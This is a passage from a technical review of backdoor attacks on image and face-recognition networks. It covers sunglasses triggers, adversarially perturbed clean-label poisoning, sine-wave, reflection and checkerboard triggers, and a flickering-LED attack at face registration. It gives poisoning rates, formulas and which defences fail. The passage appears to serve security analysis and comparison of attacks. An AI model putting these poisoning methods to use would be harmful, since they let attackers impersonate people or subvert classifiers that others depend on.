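This is how strongly one training step pushes up the label's score. For a genuine photograph of the target that the network already recognises with $p = 0.99$, the push is only 0.01. For a stranger in sunglasses labelled with the target's name, $p$ might be 0.001, so the push is 0.999, about a hundred times as strong.

Each step strengthens the link between the label and whatever the image contains. The strangers' faces differ from one another, and if the training set also has correctly labelled photographs of them, those photographs weaken the link between their faces and the target's label. The sunglasses appear in every poisoned image and in few others, so little weakens their link to the label, and eventually the sunglasses alone raise the target's score. The same thing should happen in any network that trains this way and can detect the sunglasses,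 so the attacker doesn't need to know which network the victim uses.

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) states the general condition that poisoned images must be hard to classify without the trigger. Correctly labelled speed-limit signs with a yellow square do not meet this condition. A false label meets it automatically. An attacker who keeps the labels true has to make the images hard to classify in some other way, and knowledge of a network can help.

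Later measurements support this account. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested nine attacks, including the blended one, each time poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In every case the loss on the poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on the clean ones, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the data. Their defence therefore sets aside the images a network learns unusually early, then trains the network to unlearn them. Poison at Chen and colleagues' rate might not stand out as clearly, since the loss on poisoned images fell more slowly when they made up a smaller share of the data. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, records exceptions in which a network learned BadNets images more slowly than clean ones, although the backdoor worked in the end.

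Not every model learns the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. According to *Backdoor Learning Curves*, a model whose training strongly penalises complexity can be accurate on clean data and still resist poisoning. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's training has to assume that it is fairly ordinary.

Knowing the network could also help the attacker choose a trigger. Chen and colleagues repeated their tests on VGG-Face, a 38-layer network, training only its last layer on the poisoned data. The random pattern was far easier to plant than on DeepID, and 11 images were enough for a success rate of 99.9%. The cartoon was harder to plant. At a training ratio of 0.05, it needed 1,154 images to reach 92.7%, whereas 230 had given 95.7% on DeepID. An attacker who knows nothing about the network can't predict such differences, but can make up for them by adding more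 images.

The "No" under "Knowledge of DNN" in the 2020 comparison is therefore correct. However, the experiments give the attacker one advantage that isn't in the threat model. Chen and colleagues made the edited images from the same video collection as the training set, using separate images but the same cropping and alignment. An outsider would have to guess how the victim prepares its photographs.

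### Hidden triggers and visible false labels

Chen and colleagues tried two simple checks for poisoned images in the training data. Counting the images under each name didn't help, because the counts already varied widely before the poisoning. Removing the 5% of images that differed most from the average image left all the poisoned images in place, whether the trigger was a single photograph or a faint pair of glasses.

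A person who compared faces with names would have a better chance of spotting the poisoned photographs. Making the glasses faint hides the trigger, but the name still doesn't match the face. Unlike the trojaning attacker's labels, these false labels sit in the victim's database, so the "Yes" under "Label poisoning" marks a real weakness in the attack, at least if someone checks them. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), credits Chen and colleagues with first discussing the need for poisoned images to look unaltered.

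A defender can also examine the finished network. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a method that searches for natural-looking triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The true trigger was among the method's top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

### Five people and two real pairs of glasses

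For a physical test, Chen and colleagues chose a pair of red-framed reading glasses and a pair of black sunglasses. They photographed five of their friends wearing each pair in turn, from five angles, for a total of 50 unedited photographs.

Chen and colleagues tested one person at a time. The poisoned data always included the 20 photographs of the other four people in the same glasses, labelled with the target's name. They added between 0 and 180 edited images, made by blending a picture of the real glasses into faces from the video collection. They then trained the network and tested it on the five photographs of the remaining person, whose face was not in the training data.

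With the sunglasses and DeepID, 40 poisoned images were enough for two of the five people to pass as the target in all five photographs. For the other three, at least one photograph still failed with 200 poisoned images. The reading glasses worked less well, but everyone had at least one successful photograph with 80 or more poisoned images. Some photographs worked even when taken from so far to the side that little more than the edge of the glasses was visible.

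Chen and colleagues consider this a severe threat because each person has at least one angle at which the attack works. But one success in five is a modest result at a guarded door, where several failed attempts might attract attention.

Results also varied with the network and with how the glasses appeared in the edited images. Solid glasses gave higher success rates than faint ones. Even so, one person in the reading glasses had only a 40% success rate on DeepID with 200 poisoned images, but 80% on VGG-Face with 40. Another person reached 100% on VGG-Face with 20 poisoned images, using faint glasses, but stayed below 100% on DeepID even with 200. VGG-Face had learned all its earlier layers from clean photographs, but this gave no extra protection against the real glasses.

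With five photographs per person, a single photograph changes that person's success rate by 20 percentage points, so small differences mean little. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) describe the results as mixed and based on a small set of images, which seems fair. They then ran a larger study of worn objects. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) reports that most existing backdoors are vulnerable to transformations of the image. The glasses change shape and position in the image when a person turns their head, which may explain the uneven results.

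The experiment also lacks control photographs of the same friends without glasses, since all 50 show people wearing them. The camera photographs probably differed from the video frames in lighting and sharpness, and the network might have linked some of these differences to the target. Chen and colleagues report that the wrong glasses never activated the backdoor. That counts against this explanation if they photographed the wrong glasses in the same way, but they don't say whether they did.

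### Is "No" right under "Physically generated"?

If the heading refers to whether a real object in front of a camera can activate the backdoor, the answer for Chen and colleagues should be "Yes". The survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues similarly calls an attack physical if physical space is involved in producing the image with the trigger, so a photograph of someone wearing the glasses qualifies.

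The 2020 comparison, though, seems to apply the heading to how the training examples were made and inserted. In most of Chen and colleagues' experiments the examples were edited files, which supports the "No". The experiment with real glasses is less clear. Every run included 20 unedited photographs, but Chen and colleagues write that the attacker also needs edited images. One of their results contradicts this. The person who reached 100% on VGG-Face did so with only 20 poisoned images, which must all have been the unedited photographs. For that person and that network, the trigger was physical in training as well as in use.

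The attacker still had to place those photographs in the database under a false name. Li and colleagues emphasise this point in their 2020 comparison, and write that their physical test differs from earlier work because it requires neither specially crafted glasses nor access to the database. Only the second difference applies to the work of Chen and colleagues, who used ordinary glasses that different people could wear. The "No" is therefore right about how the poison enters the training data, but it omits that the trigger could be a real pair of glasses.

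## Three digital attacks that leave the labels correct

False labels like those in Chen and colleagues' attack can reveal which images are poisoned. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that such attacks also assume the attacker has access to the labelling process. Clean-label attacks avoid both problems by altering only images of the target class.

### Why a trigger alone is not enough

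In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry tried the simplest attack with correct labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They added a black-and-white pattern to the corner of images from one class and left the labels unchanged. Even when a quarter of the class carried the pattern, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. With false labels, 75 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000 were enough for a very effective backdoor.

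Training on an image raises its label's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network already gives that label. The network soon learns to recognise a correctly labelled bird, so $1-p$ falls close to zero and training hardly strengthens the link between the trigger and the label.

At the start of training, however, a network with ten classes gives every label a probability of about 0.1, so every image has a push of about 0.9. A trigger can gain some influence in this period, before the network has learned the ordinary features. An attacker who keeps the labels correct can therefore make the ordinary features harder to learn or choose a trigger that the network learns quickly.

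### Making the ordinary features harder to use

Turner and colleagues made the features of their poisoned images harder to learn. They wanted the images to pass human inspection, and they first showed how easily an inspection can catch false labels. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank 50,000 training images by loss, 100 of which had a trigger and a false label. About 20 of those 100 were among the 300 images with the highest loss.

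Their more successful method uses adversarial examples. An attacker normally makes these to fool a finished network, but Turner and colleagues put them in the training data. They took an image $x$ from the target class, with its true label $y$, and a network that they had already trained. They then searched for a slightly altered image that this network would find as hard as possible to classify:

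$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\| \,\le\, \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)$$

The weights $\theta$ stay fixed and the pixels change. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the altered image close to the original. Turner and colleagues settled on a distance of 300. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, so a change of that size, if spread evenly, would move each number by only about 5. The bird still looks like a bird to a person, but a network detects features of some other class in it. Turner and colleagues added the trigger only after altering the image this way.

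Suppose a half-trained network gives such an image a probability of 0.2 for "bird" instead of 0.99. The push is now 0.8, and the trigger is the only feature that all the poisoned images share and that reliably predicts their label.

The other method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. Similar lists produce similar images, so a gradual change from one list to another turns a frog smoothly into a horse. Turner and colleagues looked for the list $z_1$ that best reproduced an image from the target class and the list $z_2$ that best reproduced an image from another class. They then generated an image from a mixture of the two:

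$$x = G\big((1-\tau)\, z_1 + \tau\, z_2\big)$$

With $\tau = 0.2$, the result is still recognisably a frog. (The paper prints the two weights the other way round, but its example images and its choice of 0.2 only make sense in this order.)

With only 75 poisoned images, which is 1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the training set, the adversarial method's success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. Clean accuracy stayed at about 87%, or 92% when the network also trained on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images (data augmentation). But when Turner and colleagues poisoned every image in the target class, the network relied entirely on the trigger to recognise the class and misclassified all its clean images.

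Data augmentation at first made the attack essentially ineffective, because cropping and flipping can move the corner pattern or cut it off. Turner and colleagues then put a copy of the pattern in all four corners, and with that change augmentation made the attack more successful. They suggest that augmentation makes the ordinary task harder, which encourages the network to use the trigger.

They also made the trigger much fainter in the training images. About 300 poisoned images, or 6% of the class, were then enough for a successful attack. As in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the attacker could use a stronger trigger later. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, a fully visible one raised the success rate to almost 100%.

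Two further experiments support the explanation that the network relies on the trigger when other features are unhelpful. In one, Turner and colleagues tracked the loss on the poisoned images with the trigger removed. It stayed high throughout training, although the loss on the same images with the trigger was low, so the network had learned to classify these images mainly by the trigger.

The other experiment helps explain why adversarial changes worked better than the GAN. Turner and colleagues added random noise to the images before adding the trigger. A little noise made the attack more effective, but a lot made it less effective. A very noisy image has few features besides the trigger, so the network can classify it using even a weak link between trigger and label. That weak link then fails on a clear photograph, which has strong features of its own. GAN images tend to be blurry and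 may have the same drawback. Adversarial images contain strong features of the wrong class, so the network has to learn a link strong enough to override them.

### A wave computed from no model

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, did not try to make the images harder to classify. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is a common kind of DNN for images.) They added a faint, regular pattern to part of the target class. For traffic signs, the pattern was a sine wave:

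$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right)$$

Here $i$ is the row of a pixel, $j$ its column and $m$ the number of columns. The frequency $f$ is the number of complete waves across the image, and $\Delta$ is the strength. The wave's value depends only on the column, so it appears as soft vertical bands. At a strength of 20, a pixel with the value 100 becomes 120 at the crest of a wave and 80 in a trough. Barni and colleagues describe the result as almost invisible.

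The formula has no weights to train, but the attacker must choose a pattern that suits the images. Handwritten digits have a nearly uniform dark background, so Barni and colleagues used a ramp, $v(i,j) = j\Delta/m$, which brightens the image slightly from left to right. The ramp did not work well on photographs of traffic signs, which have much more texture. They confirmed this by testing on a network, and an attacker would presumably want to run similar tests.

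The attacker must poison a large enough share of the images for the network to learn the trigger, but a small enough share that it also learns the ordinary features. Barni and colleagues say the trigger should be a sufficient but not a necessary condition for the target class. When Turner and colleagues poisoned the whole class, their network failed on clean images because the trigger had become necessary.

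Barni and colleagues tested four target classes for digits. In each cell below, the first figure is the success rate when the ramp has the same strength in training and in use. The second is the rate when the attacker doubles the ramp's strength in use.

| Share of the target class poisoned | Target "2" (%) | Target "4" (%) | Target "7" (%) | Target "9" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77 / 91 | 23 / 34 | 28 / 45 | 67 / 86 |
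| 30% | 71 / 88 | 67 / 86 | 49 / 77 | 73 / 88 |
| 40% | 85 / 96 | 69 / 88 | 70 / 86 | 91 / 99 |

The networks still classified more than 97% of the clean digits correctly. Below a share of 20%, the success rate dropped rapidly. It also depended on the target. At 20%, the attack was more than three times as successful for "2" as for "4".

Barni and colleagues conclude that an attacker who keeps the labels correct has to poison about ten times as many images as one who falsifies them, and they cite a figure of 1–4% for attacks with false labels. But the two percentages may be shares of different totals. Falsely labelled images come from other classes, so it is natural to count them as a share of the whole training set. Forty per cent of one digit's images is only about 4% of that set. If the 1–4% refers to the whole set, most of the difference disappears.

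The results for traffic signs were weaker than the reported success rates suggest. With 20% of the target class poisoned, the rates for four target signs rose from 26–73% to 78–93% as Barni and colleagues strengthened the wave at test time. However, they averaged these rates over only the seven classes on which the attack worked best, out of fifteen that it could have changed, so the average over all fifteen must be lower. Clean accuracy was above 95% for every class, and poisoning more of the target class hardly improved the attack.

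With this method, the attacker does not have to decide in advance which images to disguise, because the poisoned images all come from the target class and the attacker can later add the wave to an image from any other class. Barni and colleagues also planted two backdoors in one network, using a ramp for one target digit and a triangular pattern for another. Both worked, although the network sometimes confused the two targets.

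### Simulated reflections

A photograph taken through a window often contains a faint second image, and people are so used to this that they ignore it. Liu, Ma and colleagues, in *Reflection Backdoor* (2020), used such second images as the trigger. (This is a different team from the one behind the trojaning attack.) They call the attack Refool and describe it with the formula

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + x_R \otimes k$$

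where $x$ is the original image and $x_R$ is the picture to be reflected. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for convolution, which replaces each pixel by a weighted mixture of the pixels around it, and $k$ contains the weights. Liu and colleagues used three versions of $k$ for three situations. If the reflected object and the scene behind the glass are equally in focus, $k$ simply dims the reflection. If the reflected object is out of focus, $k$ also blurs it. If the glass is thick, light bounces off both surfaces, and $k$ produces two copies of the reflection, slightly apart.

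Not every picture makes a good reflection, so Liu and colleagues searched for effective ones in rounds. They took 5,000 photographs at random from a public collection and gave them all the same score. In each round, they chose 200, added each to one image of the target class, and trained a network on the result. To score a reflection, they added it to images from other classes and counted how many the network assigned to the target class. Pictures that had not yet been chosen received the median score, which gave them a better chance in the next round. The search found effective reflections within nine rounds.

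Liu and colleagues tested the 200 winners on three collections of traffic signs, one of faces and one of everyday objects. Each time, they poisoned 20% of the target class, or 0.6% to 3.3% of the whole training set. For comparison, they ran the attacks by Turner and colleagues and by Barni and colleagues on the same data.

| Victim's task and network | Clean accuracy with reflections (%) | Success with reflections (%) | Success of Turner and colleagues' attack (%) | Success of Barni and colleagues' attack (%) |
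|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs, ResNet-34 | 86.3 | 91.7 | 78.0 | 73.3 |
| Belgian signs, ResNet-34 | 99.5 | 85.7 | 46.3 | 51.9 |
| Chinese signs, ResNet-34 | 95.0 | 91.7 | 63.6 | 57.4 |
| Faces, ResNet-34 | 91.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 69.0 |
| Objects, ResNet-34 | 90.3 | 82.1 | 55.4 | 63.8 |
| Objects, DenseNet | 92.6 | 75.2 | 67.4 | 68.0 |

According to Liu and colleagues, the reflections lowered clean accuracy by less than three points compared with networks trained on clean data. On the German signs, poisoning more of the target class raised the success rate until the poisoned share reached about 40%.

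They also report success rates of only 11% to 43% for BadNets, which normally works almost every time. They list BadNets as an attack with false labels, but they seem to have added its trigger to correctly labelled images of the target class, as they did for the other attacks. If so, these low rates are further evidence that an ordinary trigger does poorly when the labels are correct.

The reflection backdoor was also harder to remove. Liu and colleagues retrained the last layer of each German-sign network on clean images. One pass through these images cut the success rate of Turner and colleagues' trigger from 78% to 20%, and four passes cut that of Barni and colleagues' trigger from 73% to 25%. The reflections still worked more than 60% of the time after fifteen passes. Liu and colleagues attribute this to reflections being a natural kind of feature. The variety of the trigger may also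 help, since a defender has to remove the effect of 200 different pictures instead of one fixed pattern. When Liu and colleagues cleaned the images with reflection-removal software, the success rate fell only from 91.7% to 85.0%.

That variety could be a disadvantage in practice, because a network that has learned to respond to 200 different reflections might also respond to a reflection in an ordinary shop window. The attacker would then have little control over when the backdoor was triggered. Liu and colleagues measured success with reflections from the selected set. A test on clean images would not reveal accidental triggers unless some of the images contained reflections.

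### The victim's network and the attacker's own

The 2020 comparison lists "Knowledge of DNN" as "No" for Barni and colleagues' attack and "Yes" for the other two. In their introduction, Li and colleagues cite the reflection attack as an example of work that assumes full knowledge of the model and how its owner trains it.

All three attackers poison the data before the victim trains the network, so they cannot compute a trigger from its final weights, which do not exist yet. They might know the planned architecture, the training settings or the pretrained network the victim will start from. In the trojaning attack, by contrast, the attacker reads the weights of a finished network.

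Turner et al. and Liu et al. both used a surrogate model. An outsider with some computing power and suitable images can train or download one without access to the victim. The remaining question is how closely the surrogate has to resemble the victim's network.

The text of Turner and colleagues' paper gives some support for the "Yes." They generally assume that the attacker fully knows the network's design and training procedure and has access to similar data. Yet they computed the adversarial changes on an independent network because the attacker has no access to the victim's training.

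Turner and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows less. The victim's network was a ResNet and the surrogate was a VGG network, a pairing they chose because adversarial examples transfer relatively poorly between the two designs. They trained the surrogate on 50,000 images from CINIC-10, a different collection with the same ten classes. The attack was weaker than before but still much more effective than adding a trigger to unaltered images. An attacker without a GAN can mix the pixels of two images directly. This was generally less effective than mixing them through a GAN, but more effective than the trigger alone.

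Turner and colleagues' attack is therefore stronger when the attacker knows the victim's design, but it does not require that knowledge. The attacker in these tests did know the classes and the image size, though these describe the task more than the network.

The case for "Yes" is weaker for the reflection attack. Liu and colleagues include a table of settings in their own paper that compares five attacks: BadNets and those of Chen, Barni, Turner and themselves. It has one row for whether the labels are false, one for who trains the network and one for the kind of trigger. It has no row for knowledge of the network. In the row for the trainer, the entry is "user" for Barni and colleagues, Turner and colleagues and the reflection attack alike, so the three attacks that Li and colleagues separate have the same access here. (The table isn't entirely reliable either. It gives the adversary as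 the trainer in Chen and colleagues' attack, although their attacker only supplies images.)

Liu and colleagues also state that they used the networks from the contest only to select reflections, not as victims. They ran the contest once, on German traffic signs, and used the same 200 pictures against faces, everyday objects and the other signs. The attacker therefore doesn't need the victim's data to choose the trigger, but does need to add poisoned images to that data.

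There is less evidence on whether the surrogate needs to share the victim's network design. The surrogate and most of the victims were ResNet-34s, which may have helped the attack. In the only test on a different design, DenseNet, the success rate was 75.2%, compared with 82.1% on ResNet-34. This moderate drop suggests that a mismatched surrogate is good enough, though an attacker could not count on the same result for every network.

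Li and colleagues apply a different standard to their own attack, which has a "No" in the same row. They chose the pattern of their flickering lamp by testing it on a pretrained face recognition network, which is also a surrogate, and then found that it worked on other systems. By the standard they apply to the lamp, the reflection attack and the weaker form of Turner and colleagues' attack should also have a "No".

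The heading would be more informative if it allowed three answers. Barni and colleagues' wave requires no model, the attacks by Turner and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues need a surrogate model, and the trojaning attack needs the victim's own network. Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor has the same requirement as the trojaning attack for the teacher model, because the attacker has to alter the copy that the victim will download.

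An attacker who relies on a surrogate can also be wrong about the data. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) considers victims who enlarge their training sets with computer-generated images. Existing attacks that leave the labels correct were significantly less effective on these images. The paper's theoretical analysis links an attack's effectiveness to how sensitive the images are to adversarial changes.

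### Is a simulated reflection physical?

The trigger in the reflection attack comes from a computer, although reflections occur in the real world and the attack's formula follows the optics of a pane of glass. Liu and colleagues blended the reflections into image files both when they poisoned the training data and when they tested the networks. The entry under "Physically generated" is "No" because no camera captured the trigger.

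This attack is easier to imagine in physical form than Turner and colleagues' adversarial changes. Light from a reflected object adds to the light from the scene behind the glass, as the plus sign in the formula implies. An attacker could in principle photograph real speed-limit signs through a window and submit the pictures with their true labels.

But the published success rates are weak evidence of how well this would work. The attacker would need glass between the camera and the sign, and a reflected scene that resembled one of the selected pictures. The brightness of the reflection would change with the daylight, and the camera would adjust its exposure to the whole scene. Liu and colleagues varied the brightness, blur and doubling of their reflections, which covers part of this variation but does not replace a test with a camera and a window.

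The same caution applies to Barni and colleagues' wave, which they also added digitally. However, Li and colleagues' flickering lamp leaves similar stripes in a photograph.

### A trigger derived without a model or data

Barni and colleagues showed with their wave trigger that an attacker doesn't need a surrogate model, but their attack had to poison a large share of the target class. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) states the usual view that attacks with correct labels require more poisoned images than attacks with false ones and still succeed less often. In *Checkerboard* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues challenge this view with a trigger they derive mathematically, without training a model or looking at any images.

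They start from the idea that a network will quickly learn a pattern that stands out from the natural variation of photographs. Let $\delta$ be the pattern, $\alpha$ its strength and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how pixel values vary and how they vary together. Yang and colleagues measure how well the best single weighted sum of pixel values can separate images with the pattern from images without it. Their measure is the squared distance between the two averages, divided by the variation within the two groups. It comes to

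$$\text{separation} = \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

The inverse of $\Sigma$ gives a shift more weight in directions where images vary less. Photographs differ widely in brightness, so brightening a whole photograph stands out far less than an equally large change of a kind that almost never occurs in photographs.

The attacker does not know $\Sigma$, and estimating it would take many images. Yang and colleagues replace it with a general assumption, which is that neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. Let $g_i$ be the pattern's value at pixel $i$, between $-1$ and $1$ and the same for all three colours. The problem is then to find the largest value of

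$$\lambda \sum_{(i,j)} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2$$

where the first sum covers every pair of horizontal or vertical neighbours, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The difference between two neighbours is greatest when one is $1$ and the other $-1$, which contributes 4 to the first sum. A chessboard achieves this for every pair at once, and it also gives every pixel the largest possible square. No pattern can do better, whatever the values of the constants. The solution, for the pixel in row $u$ and column $v$, is

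$$g_{u,v} = (-1)^{u+v}$$

or the same pattern with light and dark exchanged. Applied to an image, it makes alternate pixels very slightly lighter and darker.

The trigger may require no data, but the attacker still needs access to images of the target class to poison some of them. Yang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs; CelebA-8, in which faces are sorted by make-up, smile and open mouth; and IN-100, which has 100 classes of larger photographs. The last column of the table lists the most successful of the optimised attacks with the same limit on how far each pixel could change.

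| Collection | Share of the target class poisoned (%) | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned network (%) | Clean accuracy, poisoned network (%) | Checkerboard success (%) | Best optimised attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 94.1 | 94.6 | 95.7 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 76.8 | 76.7 | 96.4 | 11.4 |
| CelebA-8 | 0.04 | 79.5 | 79.2 | 100 | 47.8 |
| IN-100 | 40 | 70.3 | 69.9 | 83.8 | 57.7 |

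On CIFAR-10, 0.4% of the target class is 20 images, and even a single poisoned image gave a success rate of 74.4%. Some of the optimised attacks needed a surrogate network, including Narcissus, which optimises its trigger on one. Yang and colleagues gave these attacks a surrogate with the same design as the victim's network, which should have been an advantage. The optimised attacks took between about 1,000 and 100,000 seconds to prepare the poisoned images, while the chessboard took less than a tenth of a second.

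Yang and colleagues ran these tests themselves, using few poisoned images and faint changes, which suit their method. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, they poisoned 500 images, or 10% of the target class, and ran each of the other attacks with its published settings. Several of the optimised attacks then had success rates above 90%, and the chessboard reached 100%. On IN-100, an attack that edits features of the image's content, and so has no comparable limit on pixel changes, did better than the chessboard, with a success rate of 93.4%.

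The test with 500 images also helps show how useful a surrogate model is. Barni and colleagues' wave, which needs no model, succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 23.1% for Turner and colleagues' method, which needs one. The 23.1% is surprisingly low, since Turner and colleagues had exceeded 50% for half of the classes with 75 images. Differences in data augmentation or in the corner trigger may explain part of the drop from their earlier results.

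Yang and colleagues also checked whether their assumption about photographs had weakened the attack. They estimated the real covariance from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and searched for the best brightness pattern by computer. The resulting pattern looked like an irregular chessboard and succeeded 93.5% of the time, slightly less often than the regular one. Random noise of the same strength succeeded less than 1% of the time, so the arrangement of the pixels matters.

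The theory doesn't fully predict which patterns a network will learn, because it measures how far a pattern stands out from natural images and leaves out the effects of training. Fine horizontal and vertical stripes get the same score on a square image, but in the experiment the horizontal ones succeeded 58.4% of the time and the vertical ones 84.0%.

The success rate also depended on the type of network. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, it was between 89% and 99% on four convolutional networks, but 50.2% and 35.8% on two transformers, a newer design that usually needs more training data. With 100 poisoned images, the rates on the transformers rose to 76.1% and 53.6%. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's network therefore can't be sure how many images will be enough, which was also true of Chen and colleagues' attack.

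Several defences failed against the chessboard trigger, including Li, Koren and colleagues' search for images that a network learns unusually early. The loss on the chessboard images did not fall early and was sometimes higher than on clean ones. After this defence, the backdoor on CIFAR-10 still worked 97.6% of the time. The defence may have failed because only 20 images carried the trigger and the network also had to learn their ordinary features.

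Blurring was far more effective. A strong blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, so the light and dark squares cancel out. This reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero on CIFAR-10 and to between 10% and 13% on IN-100. Yang and colleagues then made each square of the chessboard two pixels wide and poisoned more images, which raised the success rate under strong blur to between 51% and 71%. Using a stronger trigger at test time raised it further.

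A slightly out-of-focus camera blurs an image in much the same way. Its pixels would also have to line up with the squares of a printed chessboard, which is practically impossible when the distance to the object varies. The chessboard trigger is therefore even more limited to digital attacks than the simulated reflection, and attackers who want to use real objects with correct labels need coarser patterns that a camera can record.

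## Flickering LED light during face registration

Li and colleagues use a pattern that is coarser than the chessboard and forms inside the camera. Their attacker replaces the lamp in the room where people register for a face recognition system. The new lamp looks steady to everyone present, but its flickering leaves bright and dark stripes across every face the camera photographs. This is the only attack in the 2020 comparison with a "Yes" under "Physically generated" and a "No" under the other two headings.

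### How a camera turns flicker into stripes

An LED can switch on and off far faster than a person can see. Li and colleagues put the limit of human vision at about 70 flashes a second. *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks* (Stein and Stern, 2023) explains that the eye adds up light over a much longer time than a camera spends on one row of pixels.

Most phone cameras have a rolling shutter, which means that the sensor exposes one line of pixels after another instead of the whole picture at once. The light that pixel $j$ of line $i$ collects is

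$$Q_{i,j} = \alpha_{i,j} \int_{t_i}^{t_i+t_e} \ell(t)\, dt$$

where $\ell(t)$ is the brightness of the lighting at time $t$, $t_e$ is the exposure time and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the share of the light that reaches the pixel from that part of the scene. Each line has its own starting time $t_i$. Under a steady lamp the starting time makes no difference, but under a flickering one some lines catch more light than others.

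If each line's exposure catches either two or three flashes, depending on when it starts, the lines that catch three are 50% brighter than the others. Because the lines start at even intervals, the bright and dark lines form regular bands. Other light weakens the bands. If daylight adds as much light to every line as ten more flashes would, the totals are 12 and 13, a difference of only 8%. A long exposure also weakens the bands, because a line that catches 31 flashes is barely brighter than one that catches 30.

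Li and colleagues observed both effects. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) also warns that camera settings and lighting may affect how well rolling-shutter attacks work.

Li and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of two face networks responded mostly to edges and colours, so they chose stripes, which have many edges. To add colour, they used red, green and blue LEDs that flicker differently, so each colour leaves its own stripes while a person sees one constant mixture.

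### A correctly labelled image supplied by the victim

The victim registers under the lamp, and the system stores the striped photographs under the victim's real name. The attacker doesn't edit any files, change any labels or access the database. Later, the attacker stands under a similar lamp and tries to pass as the victim.

Li and colleagues consider two kinds of system. In one, which they call face recognition, the network has one output for each registered person, and the owner retrains it when someone new registers. The striped photographs then become training examples.

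In face verification, nobody retrains the network. It turns a face into a representation, and the system compares this list of numbers with the one from the registered photograph. If $x_v$ is the victim's face, $x_a$ the attacker's and $\Delta$ the stripes, the attacker gets in when

$$D\big(f_\theta(x_a + \Delta),\, f_\theta(x_v + \Delta)\big) \le \delta$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the two lists and $\delta$ is the largest distance the system accepts. The attack does not change the weights $\theta$.

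The stripe pattern has to be strong enough to affect the network but weak enough for the system to still find a face in the picture. Li and colleagues searched for such a pattern with an evolutionary method, which tries many patterns and builds new ones from the best. A pattern scored a point for each pair of different people whom the system took for the same person when both had the stripes, if a face detector still found both faces. They ran the search on the public face network SphereFace, with photographs from the public collection Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), and used only the network's yes-or-no decisions.

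When Li and colleagues tried five other flicker speeds on a retrained network, the success rate ranged from 6% to 81%, all below the 89% for the best pattern from the search.

### The 88% in simulation

Most of the experiments involved no lamp. Li and colleagues calculated the stripes and added them to existing photographs.

The researchers used VGGFace, a network pretrained on 2.6 million images, for recognition. They gave it a new last layer and retrained it on two datasets: PubFig, with 105 public figures, and the YouTube faces that Chen and colleagues had used, with 1,283 people. Each person had 40 training images. The researchers chose one person as the victim, added stripes to 20 of that person's images, and tested striped photographs of 95 or 312 outsiders. They repeated this ten times for each dataset.

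They tested verification on pairs of LFW photographs, using SphereFace and two commercial services, Baidu and one that the paper calls Clarify. They set the acceptance threshold so that a system would accept 0.1% of pairs showing different people when the photographs had no stripes.

Each attacker had three attempts, because real systems often block a user after several failures. The attack counted as a success if any attempt worked. In the simulation, the attempts differed in the timing of the red light, which shifts the red stripes.

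| System | Type | Success, plain stripes (%) | Success, coloured stripes (%) | Victim accepted without stripes, after coloured registration (%) | Faces found under coloured stripes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace, PubFig | Recognition | 76.6 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 91.8 |
| VGGFace, YouTube | Recognition | 72.9 | 86.0 | 100 | 78.9 |
| SphereFace | Verification | 34.1 | 81.7 | 91.7 | 93.9 |
| Baidu | Verification | 16.8 | 88.1 | 92.3 | 95.2 |
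| Clarify | Verification | 65.3 | 85.2 | 84.4 | 85.7 |

The paper's summary gives a peak of 88%, which fits two different results. One came from a network trained on the striped images in the PubFig test, and the other came from an unmodified network at Baidu.

Allowing three attempts raises the success rate considerably. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of three succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^3$. A rate of 88% then corresponds to $p \approx 0.51$, so a single attempt would work about half the time. Chen and colleagues counted single photographs, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

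The recognition results are high for an attack with correct labels. Turner and colleagues found that an ordinary corner pattern mostly failed even when a quarter of the target class carried it. One likely reason for the difference is that the share was larger here. The 20 striped images made up half of the victim's images when they replaced the originals and a third when they were added to them, though only about 0.5% of the whole PubFig training set and 0.04% of the YouTube one. Another reason, suggested by the verification results, is that face networks already give striped faces of different people similar representations, so a new last layer can easily link the stripes to the victim's name. Yao and colleagues had to alter a teacher network to get this kind of similarity.

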